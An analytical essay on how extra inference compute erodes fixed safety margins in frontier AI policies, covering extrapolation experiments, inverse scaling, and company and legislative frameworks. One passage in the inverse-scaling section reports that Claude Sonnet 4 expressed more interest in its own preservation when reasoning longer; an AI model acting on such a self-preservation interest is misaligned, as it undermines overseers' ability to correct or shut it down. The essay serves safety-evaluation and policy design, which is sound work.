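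The percentage applies to compute, not the number of tasks. In Tillman's example, ordinary tasks take 10¹⁷ FLOP and one outlier takes 10²¹, as much as 10,000 ordinary tasks combined. The outlier stays within the remaining 1% only if the training run includes about a million tasks. That number is plausible, since R1-Zero made over 5 million attempts at problems during training.

Two quantities describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier part of the curve would predict:

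$$\text{score}(C) = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

C is the inference compute, and f is the curve fitted to results below N. Suppose a model scores 40% at N and its curve predicts 50% at 10N. If it scores 45% there, p is 0.5. If p is 1, the model's score keeps following the curve beyond N, and if p is 0, the score stops improving at N.

The ceiling is closely related to K, the useful range beyond a tested budget. If testers use a budget B and the ceiling is M times N, then

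$$K = \log_{10}\frac{M N}{B}.$$

For example, if N is the compute for 100,000 tokens and the ceiling is 1, a test at 100,000 tokens covers the whole useful range. If the ceiling is 1,000, inference could usefully increase by another 3 OOM. A developer who improves extrapolation can therefore increase K without giving the model longer tasks in training.

Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 couldn't do this, and that AI companies began to master it only in the year to November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cyber tasks. Tillman thinks that in many cases there will be no absolute ceiling, or one at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times N. Either would make the useful range much larger than any controlled experiment has shown.

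### Experiments beyond the training budget

*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best early evidence for the claim about older models. It tested several open reasoning models on AIME 2025 with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets. Accuracy barely improved beyond the training budget, with virtually no gain between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

They explained this with a simple model of reasoning as a series of attempts inside one long answer. If each attempt fails with probability p (a different p from Tillman's) and the model can recognise a correct answer, its chance of failing k times is

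$$p^k.$$

Training can lower p by improving each attempt, or raise k by getting the model to make more attempts. Suppose one model fails 70% of its attempts and stops after three, while another fails 80% but continues until it succeeds or the budget runs out. With a budget of five attempts, they succeed 66% and 67% of the time, so a tester would rate them about equal. With a budget of ten, the first still succeeds 66% of the time, but the second succeeds 89% of the time.

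A tight token limit during training tends to produce the first kind of model, because an attempt that would have succeeded with more tokens gets no reward. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with 4,000 tokens did best at that budget but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. Setting the limit very high made training harder. At a test budget of 16,000 tokens, a model trained with 16,000 did worse than one trained with 8,000. Their method, e3, starts with easy problems and a budget of 8,000 tokens, then moves to harder problems and 16,000. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens. Letting it use the larger budget on its own worked better than repeatedly inserting the word "Wait" to make it continue.

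How far a model could keep improving beyond its training budget depended heavily on whether it could check its work. On Countdown, a game about combining numbers to reach a target, models trained with a budget of 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times that budget. On multiplying large numbers, which the base model was bad at checking, 16 times the budget added at most 2 points. After the researchers taught the model to verify its multiplication, it extrapolated much better to larger budgets.

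*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu et al., 2026) extended the range further by changing how the model reasons. The model works on a problem, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the full reasoning, and starts again from the summary, so no single stretch of reasoning needs to exceed the length used in training. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens, accuracy on problems from the HMMT mathematics tournament rose from 40% at that budget to nearly 70% at 512,000 tokens, or about 20 points per OOM. On IMO-AnswerBench, another set of maths problems, it rose from 41% at 16,000 tokens to 58% at 256,000, or about 14 points per OOM.

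| Model or method | Largest budget with a reported gain, relative to training | In OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Most open models tested by Setlur and colleagues | About 1 time | 0 |
| e3 on competition maths | 2 times | 0.3 |
| Other training methods, according to Wu and colleagues | 3 to 4 times | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Models trained on Countdown | 8 to 16 times | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Reasoning Cache on HMMT | 32 times | 1.5 |

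The figure of 32 may somewhat overstate how far the last model went beyond its training. Each training attempt was short, but some began from saved summaries of earlier work, so the model had practised the later stages of a long solution. The untrained model also benefited from the procedure, though less, so part of the longer range comes from the procedure and would be available for some older models too. Agents that condense their earlier work, like those in AISI's cyber tests, use a similar idea.

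Newer models don't automatically have a longer useful range. *Budget Internalization* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a fixed budget still improves accuracy near that budget but stops the gains at larger ones. This happened on AIME with models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families, and also after training on a different collection of reasoning tasks. The tradeoff between gains within the budget and gains beyond it persisted when the researchers varied the training method.

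*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November, gives a more favourable example. Its developers trained a model with varying effort settings, each with its own token budget, and a small penalty for length. On the software benchmark DeepSWE, reinforcement learning raised performance at equal output length and extended the range of budgets over which performance kept improving, so level and range can improve together. But the model had trained with these effort settings, so a longer range across them isn't necessarily extrapolation.

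Training a model to be concise can move the slope and the useful range in opposite directions. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares a model trained to reason more briefly with the original Qwen3.5-9B. On a set of hard problems, the concise model solved 27 more with 8,000 tokens (uncertainty interval 1 to 53). The models were level at 32,000 tokens, and the original was ahead with no limit. A test at only 8,000 tokens would show the concise model's improvement but not its shorter useful range.

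These experiments support Tillman's claim for small open models, but they don't settle it for o1 or R1. OpenAI hasn't published the training budgets for o1. R1-Zero may have been able to extrapolate a little, because its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its token limit late in training. If the jump came before the model had learned much from the longer attempts, it could already use up to twice as many tokens as it had trained with.

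The same lack of data makes it hard to confirm that today's leading agents extrapolate. An agent that is still improving at 50 million tokens may be working far beyond the task lengths it was trained on, or its developer may have trained it on tasks that long. For safety testing, the distinction matters more for predicting later results than for interpreting the current one. If range depends on the length of training tasks, each further order of magnitude requires much more training compute. If it depends on extrapolation, a better way of summarising or checking work could extend it with little additional training, perhaps even in models already in use.

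### When longer reasoning lowers the score

On some tasks, more inference makes a model perform worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit this effect. One task surrounds a trivial question with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The question might be how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and the answer is always 2.

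Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell as it reasoned for longer, to about 85% to 90% on the distracting maths problems and about 80% on the code tasks. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the maths and improved on the code at a higher reasoning setting. Extra reasoning can therefore improve one model's accuracy and reduce another's, even within the same generation.

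Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In one, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they drew five answers to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the second test fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but R1 showed no such pattern when asked for longer reasoning. The first method is a better test of whether length itself does harm, because in the second, confusion could cause both the longer answers and the errors.

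On some tasks, longer reasoning led models away from a sensible first guess. When Claude Opus 4 and R1 predicted students' grades from details of their lives, they relied more on plausible but misleading details as they reasoned longer. A few worked examples largely fixed this. Performance on standard arithmetic benchmarks didn't decline, so the results don't mean that long reasoning is generally harmful.

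The reasoning budgets requested from Claude and the open models, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, were small by the standards of reasoning models, so these declines are not failures of extrapolation. For tasks like these, b_I is negative, and a positive exchange rate doesn't apply. A larger budget needn't reduce what someone can get out of a model, since they can choose the shorter setting. But a single test at the largest budget could underestimate a model's ability, just as a test at a small budget can.

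Reasoning length can change a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer. This is another reason a safety test that measures such tendencies would need to cover several reasoning budgets.

### Models trained for heavy inference

The exchange rate could also move because developers plan for large amounts of inference when they choose a model's size. Roberts and colleagues worked out the best combination of parameters, N, training tokens, D, and number of samples, k. (N here is the number of parameters, not Tillman's threshold.) They fitted results from 106 small models to two formulas, one of which predicts the model's error, or loss:

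$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + \frac{G}{k^\gamma}$$

E is the part of the error that never disappears. The next two terms shrink as the model gets larger and trains on more data, and the last shrinks as it draws more samples. The other letters are constants fitted to the data.

This formula implies that r changes as models grow, even if they use samples in exactly the same way. Write T for the two training terms together, and suppose that T falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power −x. Comparing how quickly the error falls with each kind of compute gives

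$$r = \frac{\gamma\,G\,k^{-\gamma}}{x\,T}.$$

As training compute grows, further training has less left to improve, so T falls and r rises. More sampling lowers the numerator, which reduces r. For example, if ten times the training compute cuts T by 30%, the successor's rate is about 1.4 times as high at the same number of samples, so a rate of 0.7 would become 1. This calculation depends on the formula's assumption that the gain from sampling is the same for every model, which may not hold for reasoning models.

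The second effect comes from model size, since a smaller model can draw more samples for the same compute. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend much smaller models, trained on much more data, than the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. They compared models with the same training compute and the same inference compute:

| Task | Best small model with extra training data | Best model under the usual rule |
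|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9%, 37 million parameters | 27.3%, 455 million parameters |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9%, 37 million parameters | 18.4%, 901 million parameters |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6%, 84 million parameters | 5.8%, 901 million parameters |

This inference budget allowed 27 samples from the 37-million-parameter model but only about one from the 901-million-parameter model. The scores measure coverage, so they assume a perfect checker. Smaller models with extra training data still did better after fine-tuning, although the recommended shift in size was less extreme.

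A developer who followed this advice could produce a model that does poorly on a single answer but well with many. A test with one or a few samples would underestimate this model more than the previous one. A token limit could also give the wrong impression of how much room is left to increase inference. The 37-million-parameter model uses about 24 times less compute per token than the 901-million-parameter one, so it can generate about 24 times as many tokens with the same compute. That is 1.4 OOM more tokens, if the model can still make use of them.

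These experiments stop at 901 million parameters and use simple tasks, so the gains may be quite different for leading models. Google has already trained a small model, Gemma 2-9B, on 8 trillion tokens, almost 900 per parameter. If developers start choosing model sizes to suit long reasoning or many parallel attempts, a rate measured on earlier models could become outdated before anyone invents a better way to use inference.

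## What drift does to a fixed margin, and how policies have changed since 2025

A safety margin holds if extra inference can't carry a model across it. Suppose someone gives a model k times the inference compute that the testers used. That is log₁₀ k orders of magnitude (OOM) more, but only the first K of them raise the score, and each of those is worth r OOM of training compute. Suppose also that the policy left a margin of M OOM, and that other progress since the test, such as further training or better fine-tuning, has used up U of it. The margin covers the extra inference only if

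$$r \cdot \min(\log_{10} k,\; K) \;\le\; M - U.$$

A sixfold margin in effective compute, like those Anthropic and Google DeepMind once set, is 0.78 orders of magnitude (OOM). The table applies the test to a 100-fold increase in inference compute, assuming other progress has used up none of the margin. The inputs are illustrative. The two rates are Ord's rough rule for pretraining and Jones's result for Hex, and the useful ranges are round numbers.

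| r | K | Gain from 100 times the inference | Equivalent increase in training compute | Does a sixfold margin hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 OOM | 4.7 times | Yes |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 OOM | 7.1 times | No, narrowly |
| 0.67 | 2 | 1.34 OOM | 22 times | No |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1.70 OOM | 50 times | No |

If the useful range grows enough, the margin fails even at a constant rate. With r fixed at 0.67, this happens once K passes 1.16, meaning that extra inference still helps beyond about 15 times the tested budget. Starting from the top row, raising the rate to 0.85 multiplies the gain by 1.5, while adding one OOM of range multiplies it by 4.7. The 2026 evidence is stronger for a growing range than for a rising rate, so a policy that tracked only r could miss the main problem.

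Even in the case where the margin holds, only 0.11 OOM is left, a factor of about 1.3. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic used to allow between tests, would be about 0.6 OOM, more than five times what is left.

The right value of k depends partly on cost. AISI's cyber attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each, so attempts with 100 times as many tokens would cost roughly $1,000 each, which many attackers could afford. For a test that already spends $1,000 per attempt, the same factor would raise the cost to $100,000. The affordable k also grows as inference gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index falls by a median factor of 73 per year. That figure includes the benefit of switching to newer models, so the cost of running one particular model falls more slowly.

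### The companies' frameworks

Neither of the companies that set a sixfold buffer still has one. Anthropic dropped its buffer in October 2024, and its review of the policy's first year shows that it had been hard to use. Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observations and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked basic methods such as chain of thought and choosing the best of several answers. Both methods use extra inference compute, so those tests probably started with much less of it than even a casual attacker would use. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

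Anthropic's other number, the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered new tests, lasted until the company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also analyses a model separately when it releases one that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number. Both triggers concern new releases or internal models, so if users found a way to get much more from an already released model by using ten times the tokens, Anthropic might not have to cover this until its next regular report.

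One of the policy's thresholds depends on the cost of inference, although the policy sets no inference budget for tests. Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which it defines as within a factor of 5. A model that could do the work at 20 times the cost of the staff wouldn't meet this condition, but the same model would if the price of running it fell by three-quarters. The threshold's alternative condition, which doesn't mention cost, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that Anthropic can plausibly attribute to automation.

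OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the rule that triggered tests at each doubling of effective compute. OpenAI now assesses each frontier model before release, along with internal agents that substantially advance the frontier and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model. Testers are supposed to use the most capable settings, and OpenAI treats each round's result as a lower bound because methods keep improving. That is sensible when the capability curve may still be rising, but the framework gives no estimate of how far above the bound the true value might be.

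*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this framework after a model called Astra came close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests led the company to conclude on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Given "the right tools and access", a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The definition covers abilities that appear only with heavy inference, but it sets no token budget for testing, so a test that used less inference could have led to a different classification.

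Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions of its Frontier Safety Framework also dropped the sixfold figure. The company now tests its most powerful models regularly and sets an alert threshold to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In effect, this allows for drift without specifying a number, because the company can test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the buffer too small.

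### The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with inference more directly than the other texts now in place. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

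The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that stop working. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, so signatories can choose the value of M in the test above, as long as they consider everything that could use it up.

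Inference also appears in three of the Code's other provisions. Its rules on elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, give adapting test-time compute as an example of a suitable technique and require testers to match what a realistic attacker could achieve. The Code also lists inference compute among the measures companies can use to set trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments. And a company has to update its report on a model when the case for the model's safety weakens materially, for instance because more inference compute has made the model more capable. Even without such a change, it generally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. A company that follows these provisions carefully would notice a longer useful range, but the Code lets the company choose which budgets to test.

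California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the compute used to run the finished model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, and must review it every year, but the law doesn't require a safety margin. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Each developer's framework explains how it decides what counts as a substantial modification, so companies could differ on whether a much larger reasoning budget qualifies.

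New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also sets no safety margin. Companies have begun to publish separate documents to meet such rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code.

| Document | Fixed number | Treatment of inference | What triggers a new assessment or report |
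|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024 and its fourfold trigger in 2026 | No test budget, but one threshold depends on running costs | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Dropped its doubling trigger | Most capable settings, no stated budget | A frontier release, a major internal agent or a significant change in deployment |
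| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Dropped its sixfold interval and buffer | Scaffolding and other aids, no stated budget | Regular testing, or an exceptional rise in capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Requires a margin but sets no size | Named in the rules on elicitation, trigger points and updates | Six months for the most capable models, or a material change |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations for coverage, no margin | Not counted toward the threshold | A new or substantially modified model |
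| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations for coverage, no margin | Not counted toward the threshold | Not yet in force |

The company policies no longer use fixed multiples, but the laws still use fixed thresholds. Such a threshold works tolerably well for deciding which developers a law covers, even if it is a poor indicator of danger.

### Ord's argument against training-compute thresholds

Ord thinks inference scaling could break even that use. In the February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord combines the two kinds of compute in a rule of thumb:

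$$\text{effective OOM} = \text{OOM of pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{OOM of inference}.$$

Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that, with 10,000 times the inference, performs like one trained with 10²⁷. The rule gives slightly less, about 6×10²⁶, which is still above the EU and American thresholds. The developer wouldn't have to run the model this way for everyone. Someone could use 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a few important tasks and run everything else normally.

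In the terms used here, the example assumes that K is at least 4. Ord acknowledged that many methods levelled off much earlier, and that a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But companies were improving quickly. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. This shows how widely inference budgets already varied, but it doesn't give the useful range of either model, because it compares two different ones.

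Adding inference compute to the threshold would require the law to regulate uses as well as models, because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on what each user does with the model. Ord suggests instead a rule that would cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus models above a lower figure such as 10²⁴ if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. This rule would be more complex and less clear-cut. Regulators would have to decide what counts as training for heavy inference, which is difficult now that most leading models are reasoning models.

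Ruiloba Portilla replies that training compute still limits what inference can achieve. The evidence is that scores on the question benchmarks plateau, and that models with more training compute score higher at any given token budget. If this pattern holds, each amount of training compute limits how far any amount of inference can raise performance, and a jump from 10²⁴ to the equivalent of 10²⁷ looks unlikely. Ruiloba Portilla still thinks thresholds should allow for some jump.

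The reply is convincing that a limit exists, but less convincing about where it is. Because the plateaus have moved to larger budgets over time, a limit measured on 2025 models may be too low for later models with the same training compute. Ruiloba Portilla also says that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, which, when answers were easy to check, had the longest useful range of any method before reasoning models. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need to know the limit for agents that can test their own work, which question-answering benchmarks don't measure.

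Ord also describes a way for inference to improve the next model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the standard example:

1. A network plays 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to play better than it could alone.
2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games.
3. The improved network, which now plays better without any search, repeats the process.

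A language model could do something similar by using a lot of inference compute to write high-quality solutions, which its developer would then use to train a successor of the same size. The successor would have some of the benefit without the extra inference on each task. In the formula for the margin, this gain belongs in U, since it raises the model's level at every inference budget.

Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss. Models are getting smaller for a given amount of training compute, and generating training data is getting cheaper, so the conditions for such a loop exist. Public data doesn't show whether companies are running one. A threshold can catch part of the effect by counting the compute used to generate data, as the AI Act's recital does.

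### MIRI's proposed treaty

Ruiloba Portilla was writing about an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, above 10²³ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla's work, done on a MIRI fellowship, is the most direct attempt so far to check these thresholds against data on inference.

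The treaty's thresholds are far below those in current law, so a gain that matters little at 10²⁶ could matter more under the treaty. The table uses Ord's rate of 0.7 to convert a model's full useful range into training compute.

| Useful range of extra inference | Model trained with 10²² FLOP performs like | Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 5×10²² | 5×10²⁴ |
| 2 OOM | 2.5×10²³ | 2.5×10²⁵ |
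| 3 OOM | 1.3×10²⁴ | 1.3×10²⁶ |
| 4 OOM | 6×10²⁴ | 6×10²⁶ |

With a useful inference range of 2 OOM, the largest permitted model would perform about as well as one trained with GPT-4's estimated compute. Keeping every model below the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP, even with 100 times the inference, would require lowering the treaty's limit to about 4×10²² FLOP. A model too small to need approval could match one at the prohibited level only if its useful range were about 2.9 OOM. That seems unlikely on hard tasks, because small models tend to fail at them however long they run. It is more plausible on tasks where a program can check thousands of attempts.

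The limit on post-training could help more than its size suggests, because reinforcement learning taught models to use long reasoning. Typical amounts in 2025 were 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have ruled out most of that range. However, a developer can also teach long reasoning by imitation, as DeepSeek did with 800,000 examples. If those averaged 10,000 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 3×10²¹ FLOP, a thirtieth of the limit. The treaty could therefore slow the growth of the useful range at the frontier without stopping smaller models from catching up.

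### Ways to keep a margin up to date

The most direct remedy is to measure a new capability curve for each model. If testers run the model at budgets up to the largest an attacker could plausibly afford, they can see whether it reaches the dangerous level without knowing r. The margin then only has to cover later progress and better methods. This is affordable for many cyber tasks but slow for the longest projects. One of Epoch AI's MirrorCode attempts ran for 19 days, and estimating a success rate reliably takes several attempts.

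Testers could also keep raising the budget until the curve flattens, which would bring K close to zero for that method. Some of AISI's curves were still rising at 100 million tokens, so this rule needs a stopping point. Testers might stop once another tenfold increase adds less than 2 points and the score is at least 10 points below the alarm level. If the slope didn't rise again, an attacker would need another five OOM to reach the alarm level. Testers would also have to rule out plateaus caused by time limits or by agents that stop early.

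Another option is to give each result an expiry date. In the only case in the first table where the margin held, 0.11 OOM remained. Anthropic once estimated that post-training enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, or 0.48 OOM. At that pace, the remaining margin would last less than three months, about half the interval that the EU Code generally allows. Expiry dates are easy to enforce, but drift is uneven. A single software update that introduces a new way of summarising long work might add an OOM of useful range, so an expiry date works best alongside a rule that requires new tests when a better method appears.

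A policy can instead allow for expected drift in advance by making the margin larger:

$$M = (r + \Delta r)\cdot\min(\log_{10} k,\; K + \Delta K) + U.$$

Suppose that r rises from 0.67 to 0.75 before the next test, K rises from 1 to 1.5, and effective compute grows fourfold. The margin would have to be 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.60 = 1.73 OOM, or a factor of 53, nearly nine times the old sixfold buffer. The early GPT generations were a factor of 100 apart in pretraining compute, so the alarm would go off most of a generation early. Developers would have to install expensive safeguards for many models that didn't need them, and would have a strong reason to argue that the forecast was too pessimistic. There are also no good forecasts of Δr and ΔK.

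A margin can also be a length of time. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed speed limits as one of five principles for legislation. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version, according to *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

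The wait doesn't depend on r or K, which helps when both are uncertain, and it gives testers time for long runs. The 14-day version is too short for one attempt like MirrorCode's longest, while 60 to 90 days would allow three or four in a row. But the proposal is meant to slow AI systems that help build their successors. It wouldn't stop a customer from using more inference, so it can't replace a margin against misuse.

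AISI's time horizons give a rough idea of how long a margin would have to be to cover extra inference. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 in 60 to 90 days. Giving the best models 20 times as many tokens increased that length about sevenfold, which is equivalent to roughly 13 months of progress at that rate. If testers used the smaller token budget and attackers used the larger one, a 90-day margin would cover less than a quarter of the difference.

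Critics think the proposed waits are also too short to serve their purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Lifland writes for, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait on every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates are very uncertain. Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

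AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026, suggests a lag of about nine months. It notes that a lag has more effect if AI research is speeding up quickly, so people who doubt it will speed up have less reason to oppose a lag. Enforcement would be harder than checking a date, because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Companies can also slow down without a formula. Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

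### The case for fixed numbers

All these remedies except the expiry date and the fixed wait require more judgement than a fixed number does, which makes them harder to apply. A developer can estimate the FLOP for a training run before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure against records of chips and running time. They don't have to agree on what a dangerous capability is, or wait for the results of a test that the developer helped to design. A training-compute threshold therefore remains useful for deciding who has to report, even when it is a poor measure of risk.

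Numerical rules are also harder for companies to dispute. AI Futures Project considers third-party risk assessment the best system in principle, but warns that companies will press the assessors to find their models safe. It proposes quotas instead, which might require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Because these quotas apply equally to every frontier company, it is difficult for a government to use them against one it dislikes. But they are crude. Most of the extra time gained from a constant quota comes early on, when models are less dangerous, and a quota for serving customers doesn't limit how much inference a customer uses on one task.

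Anthropic's recent history supports part of this case. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and says the change broke promises many people had relied on. A company can also delete a number, as Anthropic did in 2024, but outsiders can at least see exactly what it removed.

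The sixfold buffer was harder to check than a FLOP threshold, because nobody could measure how far a model was from a dangerous level in effective compute. Anthropic's own testers couldn't establish that distance in every domain. A fixed number is easy to check only when it refers to something people can count, such as tokens per attempt, attempts per task or months since the last test. A policy could fix those numbers and let the size of the margin depend on the test results. The token budget would still need revising as models changed, because tests with a fixed cap, like AISI's 2.5 million tokens, can end up missing most of what a newer model can do.
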